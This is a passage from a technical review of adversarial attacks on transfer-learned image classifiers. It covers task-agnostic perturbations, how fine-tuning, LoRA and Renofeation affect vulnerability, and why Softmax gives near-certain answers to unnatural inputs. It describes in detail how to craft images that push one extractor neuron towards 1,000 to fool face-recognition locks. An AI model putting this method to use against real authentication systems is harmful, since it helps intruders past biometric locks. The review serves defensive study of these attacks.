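With the generator trained on CIFAR-10, the classifiers kept average accuracies of 10.2%, 14.9% and 22.5%. In their paper on defences, Lei, Yang and Zhang report average clean accuracies of 93.3%, 82.6% and 88.5% for similar classifiers. The three tasks are closely related, since CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes and both include several animals. The experiments do not show how well the attack would work on a task as different as traffic signs.

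This attack is downstream-agnostic but not universal, because the generator makes a new perturbation for each picture. Lei and colleagues also tried optimising one shared perturbation, using animal photographs and seven of the encoders. Its average success rate was 34.9% on CIFAR-10, 76.1% on STL-10 and 9.1% on the animals, while the generator exceeded 99.9% on all three. A shared targeted perturbation can work on one set of pictures and fail completely on another. For the encoder NNCLR, it succeeded on 95.2% of STL-10 pictures and on none of the animals.

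The paper by Lei and colleagues does not give a numerical value for the limit on the perturbation, so visibility is hard to judge and the success rates cannot be compared directly with results at 8/255 or 10/255. Raising the weight of the feature-matching term from 2 to 5 made the changes noticeable. Without the term that preserves the picture's appearance, the altered pictures looked clearly different from the originals.

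A perturbation can be both universal and targeted if the attacker knows what the classes mean. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) introduces UnivIntruder, which uses public datasets and CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. It produces a single perturbation that makes many models assign many pictures to a chosen class. CLIP can stand in for the model under attack because it can sort pictures into new classes without further training. An attacker using UnivIntruder has to name the target class, whereas the attacker in Lei and colleagues' scenario only needs a picture.

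### Convolutional networks and transformers

Universal attacks have fooled both convolutional networks and transformers, but there is less evidence for transformers. Bai and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks, as did Zhou and colleagues in their main tests. Zhou and colleagues also report successful attacks on traffic-sign classifiers built on five versions of CLIP, three of which were vision transformers.

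Ban and Dong's attack left the transformer with 4.7% accuracy and the two ResNets with more than 20%. But the models also differed in how they were trained, so this gap does not show that transformers are weaker in general. The transformer had learned by MAE, which hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in, while the ResNets had learned by SimCLR. Another universal attack in the same tests, DR, fooled the transformer classifiers on only 27.0% of pictures and the ResNet-50 classifiers on 48.3%.

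The pretraining method can matter as much as the architecture. Ban and Dong's attack produced an average error of 59.7% on a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo, 77.8% with SimCLR and 93.6% with CLIP. The CLIP figure is close to the transformer's 95.3%, but it needs some caution. On CIFAR-100, eight of the eleven attacks on the CLIP extractor scored exactly 80.41%, which suggests that something other than the attack determined that number.

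Lei and colleagues' targeted attack worked on transformers too. Its success rate ranged from 52.5% to 99.9% on a vision transformer pretrained on CIFAR-10, and from 67.7% to 100% on a transformer version of CLIP. Mismatched training pictures again gave the lowest rates.

CLIP has become a common target because so many systems use it. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations intended to work across new pictures, subject areas, models and tasks at once. Most of the perturbations in this section have to work on new pictures and tasks but not on new models, because the attacker already has the victim's extractor.

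### Tasks other than classification

An extractor can also support image search, object detection or segmentation, and a task-independent perturbation should disrupt these too. Zhou and colleagues tested this on image search with Barlow Twins, another self-supervised encoder. The quality score for the top ten traffic sign results, where 100% is perfect, fell from 93.9% to 42.8% with the perturbation and to 11.6% with the patch.

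Ban and Dong tested an object detector and a segmentation model. Their strongest attack reduced the detector's score to 26.5, while earlier universal attacks left it between 29.8 and 34.2. The gap was smaller for segmentation, where the versions of their attack reduced the score to between 39.4 and 39.6 and the others left it between 40.6 and 42.7. They do not give the scores without an attack, so we can compare the attacks but can't tell how much damage each one did.

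An attack that changes an image's label can leave other outputs intact. When Pulfer and colleagues aimed a per-image attack at a classification head, the segmentation model on the same extractor often mislabeled the object but still outlined it almost perfectly. Their attack that targeted only the extractor's features disrupted both classification and segmentation.

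## Does retraining more of the network protect it?

Heavy retraining protects a classifier against an attacker who works from the public copy of its feature extractor, but the number of layers the builder unfreezes poorly predicts the amount of protection. Some fully fine-tuned classifiers resist almost every such attack, while others are nearly as vulnerable as frozen ones. The natural explanation is that the public copy becomes less useful to the attacker as the classifier's weights move away from the public ones.

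A short calculation makes this more precise. Let f be the public extractor, f′ the retrained one, and g(x) = f′(x) − f(x) the change that retraining made to the features of a picture x. If an attacker has altered a picture x′ to match a target xₜ in the public extractor, the mismatch in the retrained one is

f′(x′) − f′(xₜ) = [f(x′) − f(xₜ)] + [g(x′) − g(xₜ)]

The attacker has made the first bracket small but cannot see the second. Retraining protects the classifier only if it shifts the features of the two pictures differently. If it shifts every picture's features by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the features of the two pictures still match, however large the shift.

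In the earlier two-class example, the target had features (1, 3), and class B won. Suppose the attacker matches these features exactly, and retraining then shifts the altered picture's features by (1, −1) but leaves the target's unchanged. The altered picture now has features (2, 2), where the classes tie under the same head, and a slightly larger shift would restore the correct answer. The distance between old and new weights is therefore only a rough measure of protection.

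### Traffic signs and flowers

The first evidence came from Wang and colleagues, who ran their feature-matching attack on four classifiers with different amounts of retraining.

| Classifier | Frozen layers | DSSIM budget | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 0.005 or 0.01 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
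| Flowers | None of 50 | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The targeted attack on the flower classifier did about as well as chance, since picking randomly among the 101 wrong labels would produce the intended one 1% of the time. Retraining six layers of the traffic-sign classifier cut the success rate of targeted attacks to less than half that on the face classifier, but it hardly helped against attacks that aimed for any wrong label.

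The four classifiers also differ in task, network and budget, so the table cannot isolate the effect of retraining. (The paper gives two different budgets for the traffic signs.) Retraining may protect a classifier partly by limiting which layers the attacker can imitate. On the traffic sign classifier, the attack worked best at layer 10, the deepest frozen layer. The attacker's copy of the later layers was out of date, and the features at earlier layers were harder to imitate. Even layer 10 is a difficult target. On the face classifier, which has a similar 16-layer design and where layer 10 was also frozen, imitating that layer gave the intended label in only 1.2% of attempts. Retraining the last few layers therefore removes the ones that are easiest to imitate, even if their weights change little.

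### Fine-tuning that changes very little

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet18 by following PyTorch's tutorial for telling ants from bees. The attack succeeded in 87.4% of attempts, compared with 88.0% when they froze the extractor.

They suggest that the training was too gentle to change the weights much. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 0.001, and training ran for 25 passes through the data. The flower classifier was trained at a rate of 0.01 for 150 passes.

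With only two classes, any wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted, so it is fairer to compare the 87.4% success rate with the untargeted rate for flowers, 37.25%, than with the targeted rate, 1.1%. The gap is still about 50 percentage points, although the builders of both classifiers had "fine-tuned everything".

### The same network trained in five ways

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) ran a better-controlled test in *Renofeation*. They took one ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, trained classifiers for five tasks in five different ways, and attacked them all with pictures crafted using the public model. The attack, a version of Rezaei and Liu's, drives one of the extractor's features towards a very large value and the others towards zero. The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures that the classifiers got wrong after the attack.

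| Training | Dogs | Birds | Human actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the head | 96.1% | 96.5% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 86.4% |
| Everything fine-tuned | 89.4% | 50.3% | 73.8% | 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Fine-tuned, weights held near the public ones | 94.1% | 50.1% | 92.2% | 66.7% | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuned, features held near the public ones | 95.7% | 58.8% | 93.5% | 79.7% | 43.7% |
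| Trained from random weights | 6.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 3.0% |

Full fine-tuning reduced the attack's success on every task, by 7 to 72 percentage points. The third and fourth rows show networks trained with a penalty for moving away from the public model, a common way to improve clean accuracy. The penalty on features raised the attack's success on all five tasks, and the penalty on weights raised it on every task except birds. Chin and colleagues also measured how far each network had moved, in both weights and features, and found that the attack succeeded less often as either distance grew.

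The differences between tasks fit the same explanation. The dog pictures are a subset of ImageNet, so fine-tuning probably changed the network little. The flower classifier was the most resistant, as in Wang and colleagues' test.

The perturbation budget was very large, at 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 102 steps out of 255, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well faint perturbations would work. But the size of the change does not explain the pattern, because the networks trained from random weights withstood the same attack.

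### Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA

Many builders now adapt large models by training only a small number of extra weights. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have 12,288 weights, about 2% of the 589,824 in W₀. Training only B and A saves memory and computation, but if protection depends on the network differing from the public model, LoRA should offer little protection.

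Pulfer and colleagues tested this on three vision transformers, which they adapted to ImageNet with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They then attacked the adapted models with perturbations that push the public extractor's features away from their original direction. The table shows the models' accuracy under attack on an easy ten-class subset.

| Extractor | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
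|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA offered almost no protection. It offered even less when the attacker computed the perturbations with a head for the original extractor, and accuracy fell to 5.0% to 6.1%. Full fine-tuning defeated most attacks, whether or not the attacker used such a head.

Arakelyan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning greatly weakened attacks crafted on proxy classifiers, almost regardless of what else the attacker knew. But their backbone attack, which uses only the public extractor, remained highly effective whether or not the builder had fine-tuned the weights.

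The proxies may have done worse partly because full fine-tuning moves a proxy away from the public weights in its own direction, which can leave it further from the victim than the public extractor is. This does not explain the conflict with Pulfer and colleagues, whose attack is almost the same as the backbone attack. The amount of retraining might explain it, since Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has well over a million pictures, while Arakelyan and colleagues used the far smaller CIFAR, pets and flowers sets. This is a guess, because the two studies also used mostly different kinds of network.

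A classifier that resists an attack on its final features may still be vulnerable to one on its early layers. Ban and Dong's first-layer perturbation, for example, impaired the performance of fine-tuned classifiers.

### When the attacker has no budget

Rezaei and Liu tested retraining on face classifiers built from VGG-Face, unfreezing progressively more layers while the attacker kept using the public VGG-Face model. They did not limit how much the attack could change a picture, and counted it as a success if the classifier accepted the picture as any enrolled person with high confidence. Retraining more layers lowered both the attack's success rate and the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures, but the attack stayed effective. They conclude that retraining more layers is not an effective defence, and infer that retraining cannot change the pretrained model dramatically.

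That inference is reasonable for the small dataset they used, but the ImageNet results show that it does not hold in general. The unlimited budget also favours the attacker, because a feature made extremely large may stay large after moderate changes to the weights, whereas a faint perturbation lacks that margin.

Adding new layers to the head helped even less. In a classifier for five people, going from one new layer to three lowered the share of crafted pictures accepted with 99% confidence only from 87.8% to 85.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. However, the average number of attempts the attacker needed to be accepted as each of the five people at least once rose from 48 to 257. Adding layers doesn't change the borrowed ones, so the attacker still has an exact copy of everything before the head.

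### The cost with little data

A developer with few training images may be unable to retrain enough of the network to protect it. In Wang and colleagues' smaller face test, retraining two more layers cut accuracy on unaltered images to 19.1%.

This is an extreme case, because the builder was using 3,250 pictures to adjust two fully connected layers of a 16-layer VGG network, which hold about 120 million weights. Chin and colleagues had only 20 training pictures per flower species, yet fully fine-tuning their much smaller ResNet-18 gave 95.7% clean accuracy, compared with 88.5% when they trained only a new head. They had also searched for good training settings for each task.

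Full fine-tuning is sometimes possible with scarce data, but gentle training, which preserves what the network has learned, may leave it close to the public model, as in the PyTorch tutorial. More aggressive training moves it further away but can destroy the accuracy that made the pretrained model worth using.

### Starting from random weights

In Chin and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained from random weights were the most resistant, but their clean accuracy averaged only 67.9%, compared with 83.0% for the best fine-tuning method. They designed Renofeation, short for "re-training with noisy feature distillation", to recover the lost accuracy without copying the public weights.

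The builder starts with a network of the same design and random weights throughout, then trains it on the new task to minimise

cross-entropy + λ · Σₗ ‖fₗ(x) − fₗ⁰(x)‖²

Here fₗ(x) is the output of layer l in the new network and fₗ⁰(x) is the output of the same layer in the pretrained one. The second term is the distillation, which trains the new network to produce similar features, but only on the builder's training pictures. The two networks can still differ on other pictures, including the attacker's altered ones.

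Chin and colleagues add noise to keep the imitation from becoming too close. They randomly drop 10% of the features during training (dropout) and average the weights from many points in the training run. The table shows what each step contributes, averaged over the five tasks. The first row is the fine-tuning method that holds features near the public ones.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
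|---|---|---|
| Public weights, with distillation | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Random weights, with distillation | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| The same, plus dropout | 81.9% | 14.2% |
| The same, plus weight averaging | 82.0% | 12.0% |
| Renofeation (both) | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| Random weights, no distillation | 67.9% | 5.5% |

Discarding the public weights more than halved the attack's success and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding the noise then removed most of the remaining success with almost no further loss of accuracy. On three other convolutional networks, the attack's average success rate against Renofeation was between 4.4% and 6.9%.

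Clean accuracy fell more on the dogs than on average, from 84.4% to 78.1%. Chin and colleagues suspect that 12,000 training pictures were too few to recover everything the pretrained model had learned about dogs. With only a third of the training data, the average loss in clean accuracy rose to 2.7 points, but the attack still succeeded only 9.3% of the time. Training also takes longer, at 90,000 steps instead of 30,000.

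Renofeation has so far been tested only against weak attacks, all crafted on the public model and designed to increase the same single feature. An attacker who knew about the defence could collect similar pictures, train a substitute model with the same method and craft the attack on that. Chin and colleagues do not report such a test, nor one with a white-box attacker, who would have access to the retrained model itself and so would not be hindered by its distance from the public model.

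### Retraining and the white-box attacker

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, fine-tuned networks seem to withstand white-box attacks better than networks trained from scratch. The paper compares handwritten-digit classifiers trained from random weights with classifiers fine-tuned from a network trained on house numbers. Under single-step FGSM at the largest perturbation budget, the networks trained from scratch kept 50.86% accuracy and the fine-tuned ones kept 84.96%.

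Another of their experiments shows why this is weak evidence. They fine-tuned an MNIST network on USPS, a second set of handwritten digits, and attacked it with FGSM in two ways. Perturbations crafted on the original MNIST network reduced the fine-tuned network's accuracy to 17.53%. Perturbations crafted on the fine-tuned network itself did less damage, even though the attacker knew all its weights. A white-box attacker can also use the MNIST network, so the fine-tuned network's true accuracy under white-box attack is at most 17.53%, which is lower than the direct FGSM attack suggested.

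FGSM uses only the gradient at the original picture. The researchers found that fine-tuned networks tend to have smaller gradients there, and they suggest that this makes the networks more robust. But the loss may still rise steeply a little further away, so PGD would be a better test.

The same study also supports the link between similarity and risk. When the original digits looked more like the new ones, fine-tuned networks resisted white-box FGSM better but were easier to fool with adversarial images made using the original network.

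*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) adapted a vision transformer in seven ways, including full fine-tuning, training only a new head, and LoRA, and tracked robustness to white-box PGD throughout training. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday photographs, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps with several of the methods. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Even the peak is low for a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

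Long training moves the classifier away from the public model, which hinders a grey-box attacker, but in these tests it also made the classifier easier for an attacker with its weights to fool.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the network's growing reliance on features that predict the class but are easy to disturb. They support this with a small model in which the classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of many weak features. In their derivation, full fine-tuning doubles every weight and lets the classifier reach 99% accuracy with weaker features than before. Doubling every weight cannot have this effect, because it never changes the sign of the sum. Their error is to count each feature twice, as if the second copy were new, independent information. The explanation may still be correct, but only the experiments support it.

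No tuning method gave the best balance of clean and robust accuracy on every dataset. Li and colleagues scored each method by the area under the curve of its best combinations of the two, where higher is better. On CIFAR-10, BitFit, which trains only the constants added in each layer, scored 0.21, compared with 0.11 for full fine-tuning and 0.06 for training a new head alone. On Caltech-256, Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, scored highest at 0.34. The paper describes full fine-tuning and head-only training as poor choices on every dataset, but on Caltech-256 those methods scored 0.26 and 0.24, slightly ahead of LoRA at 0.23.

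## Why does Softmax give near-certain answers to inputs unlike its training images?

The classifier usually still ends in one weighted sum per class followed by Softmax, however much a builder retrains the extractor. These two steps can produce a confidence of almost 100% for a picture that resembles nothing in the training set. An attacker can use this to get past a face-recognition lock without a photograph of anyone the lock is trained to recognise.

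### From a large feature to a near-certain answer

Dividing one Softmax output by another cancels the sum they share and leaves

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

A gap of 1 between two logits therefore means odds of 2.7 to 1, a gap of 5 means 148 to 1, and a gap of 10 means about 22,000 to 1.

If b is zero, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the features. The cat picture in the first example had the features (2, 1) and a confidence of 70.5%. The features (20, 10) give logits of 20, 10 and −10 and a confidence of 99.995%. The calculation does not compare (20, 10) with the features of the training pictures, so the confidence would be the same even if no training picture had produced a feature above 3.

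A single feature can have this effect. Suppose a head for two people has weights of 0.05 and 0.03 on one neuron, and all the other features are zero. The logit gap is then 0.02*a*, where *a* is the neuron's output, or activation.

| Activation | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.48 | 62% |
| 50 | 1 | 73% |
| 230 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ |

Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the last value to exactly 1.

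Many different feature vectors also produce the same output. With five classes, Softmax depends on only four independent gaps between class scores, so a vector of 4,096 features can shift in at least 4,092 independent directions without changing the answer or its confidence. In *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) give this as the reason an attacker does not need to know what a real person's features look like.

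### Scaling a picture until the classifier is certain

An attacker can use large features only if some picture produces them. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for the common family of networks that use ReLU, inputs that produce large features exist in almost every direction. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

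A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region its logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a. Now take any picture x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor α. The scaled picture moves outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot re-enter one that it has left, and because there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one for good. From there on, the gap between classes k and l is

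α (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)

where v_k is the row of V for class k. The gap between the leading class and every other class grows without limit, so the confidence approaches 100%. The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region, and it excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the lead. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to lower overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger.

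Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because their pixel values have a limited range, so they also measured confidence on noise with valid pixel values. The fourth column below shows the confidence after they used PGD to raise it further, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. The last column gives the median factor by which they had to multiply random noise, ignoring the limit on pixel values, to reach 99.9% confidence.

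| Training data | Confidence on test pictures | On noise | On noise after PGD | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% | 9.9 |

At least 98.7% of the scaled noise images still received a confidence above 95% after being clipped to the valid range. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about seven-eighths of its values to the maximum, so the CIFAR-10 network was typically near-certain about an almost white picture.

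The proof covers only ReLU networks, a limit that *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes is often overlooked. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, contain layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs for each input to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data, though the proof concerns infinitely wide networks that predict numbers rather than classes. A bounded output can still mean high confidence, because a logit gap of 20 is enough for near-certainty.

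### Fooling images

Valid pictures that are meaningless to people can also get a confident answer. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such "fooling images" with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a collection of pictures and keeps the ones the classifier assigns to each class with the highest confidence. For each of the ten digits, 50 rounds were enough to produce pictures resembling television static that a handwritten-digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

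Static worked less well on AlexNet, a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 21.59%, although the pictures for 45 classes reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved pictures from formulas that tend to produce symmetry and repetition, and the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. These pictures often contain a distinctive element of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Removing repeated copies of such an element lowered the confidence slightly in many pictures, as one would expect if each copy adds to a weighted sum.

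One explanation is that training sets the boundaries between classes, but the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that real pictures occupy. The classifier therefore gives high confidence to a picture deep inside the region, even if it is nowhere near a real example.

Softmax may sometimes have made fooling harder. The patterns for dog and cat breeds got unusually low confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a picture with a high logit for one breed also had high logits for similar breeds, so Softmax split the probability among them. They add that ImageNet's many pictures of dogs and cats may also have made those classes harder to fool.

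Nguyen and colleagues warned that someone might use such images to deceive a face or voice recognition system. Their method scored each candidate image with the classifier under attack. An attacker doesn't need to do this with a transfer-learned classifier, because they can prepare the images on the public feature extractor.

### Driving up one neuron at a time

Feature matching requires a photograph of the person being impersonated. Rezaei and Liu designed an attack for an intruder who has no such photograph and does not know who the lock recognises. The intruder needs only the public extractor, which was VGG-Face in their main tests.

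The intruder chooses one neuron, i, in the extractor's last layer and starts from any picture, such as a blank one. Gradient descent then changes the pixels to

minimise γ (fᵢ(x) − 1000)² + β Σ_{l≠i} max(0, f_l(x))²

Here the features are the values before the final ReLU. The first term pulls the chosen neuron towards 1,000, and the second pushes all other positive values towards zero. An ordinary squared error would also pull negative values up to zero, which is unnecessary because ReLU sets them to zero anyway. Rezaei and Liu found ordinary squared error very inefficient. They set γ to 1 and β to 0.01, so a chosen neuron 10 below its target adds 100 to the loss, while any other neuron at 10 adds 1.

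If the search succeeds, the logit of class k is about

z_k ≈ 1000 · W_kᵢ + b_k

and the class with the largest weight on neuron i wins. The constants in b, which a zero-feature picture can reveal, usually matter little at this scale. The intruder submits the picture and, if the lock rejects it, moves on to the next neuron. For VGG-Face, there are at most 4,096 pictures to try. The intruder can make the whole set once, at up to 50,000 gradient steps per picture, and reuse it on every classifier with a frozen copy of the extractor.

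The activation of 1,000 is far outside the normal range. In ordinary face photographs, the largest feature averaged about 24, and the highest value Rezaei and Liu observed was 47. In the two-person example above, an activation of 47 would give a confidence of only 72%. The attack compensates for the missing features by making one feature extremely large, so one proposed defence is to cap activations.

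### How often the crafted pictures worked

Rezaei and Liu built classifiers for 5 to 20 public figures, using equal numbers of training photographs per person. The table shows the share of crafted pictures that the classifier assigned to any person with confidence above 95% or 99%, and the average number of attempts needed to trigger every person at least once at 99%. The last row comes from a single classifier, and the others are averages over 50.

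| People | Clean accuracy | Above 95% | Above 99% | Attempts to trigger everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.12% | 91.68% | 87.82% | 48 |
| 10 | 98.43% | 88.87% | 83.07% | 150 |
| 15 | 97.16% | 87.79% | 82.05% | 323 |
| 20 | 96.87% | 87.17% | 79.16% | 413 |

A stricter confidence threshold gives little protection. With two classes and one neuron at 1,000, a weight difference of 0.0029 gives 95% confidence, and a difference of 0.0046 gives 99%. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% lowered the attack's success rate by only 4 percentage points with five people and 8 with twenty.

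The attack is much less efficient at triggering a particular person. If each successful picture had been equally likely to trigger any person, triggering all five people would have taken about 13 attempts on average, and triggering all twenty about 91. It actually took roughly four times as many because some classes have the largest weight on many more neurons than others.

Uneven training data made this worse. When Rezaei and Liu trained on all the available photographs, which ranged from 39 of the least photographed person to 530 of George W. Bush, the number of attempts for twenty people rose from 413 to 2,836, and the share of pictures above 99% confidence rose from 79.16% to 82.93%. They found slightly larger weights for people with more photographs, which makes those people's classes easier to trigger and the others harder.

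A limit on the number of attempts would therefore protect an account that accepts only its owner more than a door that opens for any employee. Rezaei and Liu argue that such limits do not work because the first picture usually succeeds. That is true of the door, but the account is harder to break into, especially if few neurons trigger the owner's class.

### Comparison with strangers' faces and a black-box attack

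In the same five-person test, the classifier also assigned more than 99% confidence to one of the enrolled people for 12.60% of unaltered photographs of people who were not in its training images. The attack's rate of 87.82% is much higher, but a lock that admits one in eight strangers is already insecure. At that rate, an intruder with ten photographs of different strangers would have about a 74% chance of getting in without creating an adversarial image. Much of the danger therefore comes from using a classifier as a lock when it has no option for "none of these people", which a reject class is meant to provide.

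Rezaei and Liu also compared their attack with ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. ZOO succeeded in 18.20% of cases with its default settings and in 76.12% after they tuned it to aim for 99% confidence. It needed 1,036,800 queries to the classifier, whereas each crafted picture needed only one.

This comparison favours their method in one respect, because ZOO also tries to keep the change to the picture small. But the difference in queries is large enough to matter in practice whatever the success rates, since a service could easily notice or block a million attempts.

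### The attack on speech recognition

The attack also worked on a classifier of spoken words. Rezaei and Liu took a network trained on spoken digits and retrained its last layer to recognise commands such as "left" and "stop". With 5 classes, the classifier gave 98.21% of the crafted inputs a confidence above 99%, and this share fell to 93.75% with 10 classes and 84.17% with 15. Triggering every class took 37, 114 and 812 attempts respectively. Accuracy on normal inputs fell from 97.38% with 5 classes to 85.72% with 15.

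More training data made the head more accurate on real inputs but no less vulnerable to artificial ones. With six commands, increasing the number of recordings per command from 50 to 2,000 raised clean accuracy from 77.56% to 92.04%, while the attack's success rate rose from 95.00% to 97.81%.

The attack directly altered the network's input, a table of numbers describing the frequencies in a recording. An intruder speaking into a microphone would also have to find a sound that produces the altered table.

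### A threat to authentication

The attack doesn't limit how much it changes an image, so its success is poor evidence that subtle changes can fool classifiers. On the classifier Rezaei and Liu used for this test, the success rate at 99% confidence stayed between 97% and 99% whether they started from a blank image, random noise or a face. A person checking the images could easily reject one that started from a blank image.

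An unattended lock has no such check, and the attacker does not care what the picture looks like. This makes authentication the more natural target. However, Rezaei and Liu fed the pictures to the network as files, while an intruder at a door would have to show them to a camera. The printed algorithm also has no step that keeps pixel values in the valid range. If the software lacked one too, some of the pictures may contain values that no camera can record.

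Layer normalisation would also hinder the attack if it were the extractor's last layer. After it rescales 768 features, a common number in vision transformers, their squares sum to 768, so no feature can exceed about 28 before the layer applies its learned scaling. An activation of 1,000 would then usually be impossible. Rezaei and Liu tested only convolutional networks, so their success rates may not apply to such extractors.

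### Ordinary unfamiliar pictures

Unaltered photographs can produce a weaker version of the same pattern. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared the last-layer features of an ImageNet classifier on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of photographs. The average activation was similar across neurons on familiar photographs but varied much more on unfamiliar ones, where a few neurons had sharply higher values.

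If these high values caused the overconfidence, capping every feature at a fixed ceiling should reduce it. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the classifier accepted 67.0% of unfamiliar ones without the ceiling and 58.3% with it. High activations therefore explain only part of the problem, since most of the unfamiliar pictures still passed.

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that Softmax is more useful on unfamiliar pictures than is commonly thought. An extractor learns to respond to the distinguishing features of its training classes, and an unrelated picture usually has fewer of them. Its feature vector therefore tends to be shorter, which shrinks the gaps between its logits and lowers the confidence.

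Pearce and colleagues measured how often a classifier was less certain about an unfamiliar picture than about a familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. Networks trained from scratch averaged 88.4%, which is 11.6 points short of a perfect score. They attribute 4.2 of those points mainly to Softmax becoming too confident outside the range of the training features, and the other 7.4 to unfamiliar pictures having the same features as familiar ones. A pretrained and fine-tuned network averaged 99.5%.

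Pearce and colleagues excluded adversarial inputs, so their results are consistent with the success of the single-neuron attack. They also tested their fine-tuned classifiers on easy comparisons, such as flowers against satellite photographs. A stranger's face, by contrast, contains most of what a face extractor responds to, which may be why so many strangers' faces received high-confidence answers in Rezaei and Liu's test.

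### What Softmax contributes, and what it does not

Rezaei and Liu describe their attack as evidence of a fundamental vulnerability of the Softmax layer, by which they mean the weighted sums and the Softmax function together. Separating the two is more accurate, because the extractor makes the extreme feature possible, the weighted sums turn it into a large logit gap, and Softmax turns that gap into a confidence score.

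Softmax itself contributes to the false certainty because its output depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. Suppose a neuron's weights for two classes are −0.03 and −0.05. An activation of 1,000 then gives logits of −30 and −50, both strong evidence against their class. Softmax still assigns nearly 100% to the first class because its logit is 20 higher. Applying a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to each logit separately would give almost zero for both classes, since the outputs need not add up to one.

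With weights of 0.05 and 0.03, however, the logits are 50 and 30, and both sigmoids are almost 1. A lock that opens for any enrolled person would accept the picture with either Softmax or sigmoid outputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 inputs of random noise to each of several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any digit a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Errors | Average confidence in errors |
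|---|---|---|
| Deep network with Softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network with sigmoids | 68% | 87.9% |
| One linear layer with Softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | 0% | – |

Replacing Softmax reduced the errors by about 30 percentage points, but more than two-thirds of them remained. The noise came from a normal distribution, so about half of its values were negative, while MNIST pixels are never negative. The exact shares may therefore differ for real pictures.

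Sigmoids do not prevent small-perturbation attacks either. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested whether requiring outputs to add up to one causes high confidence on adversarial images. Under stronger attacks (budgets above 0.1), the sigmoid classifier was less accurate than the Softmax one. Without this requirement, a wrong class's score can rise without lowering any other score.

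The output of the radial basis function network in the last row of the table depends on how close an input is to a set of stored points, and approaches zero far from all of them. Hein and colleagues prove that when such a network feeds its outputs into Softmax, all the logits approach zero far from the training data and every class gets nearly the same probability. Softmax alone is therefore not enough to cause overconfidence. But these networks are hard to train well, and Goodfellow and colleagues report that the deep versions they tried had high error even on the training data.

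Training also affects this confidence. Hein and colleagues kept Softmax but trained a CIFAR-10 network to give all classes equal probabilities on noise, including noise altered with PGD to raise the network's confidence. Average confidence on the altered noise fell from 100% to 11.2%, close to the 10% that equal probabilities would give, and test error fell slightly, from 8.87% to 8.44%. Multiplying random inputs by a large enough factor still produced near-certain answers, as the theorem implies, but the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

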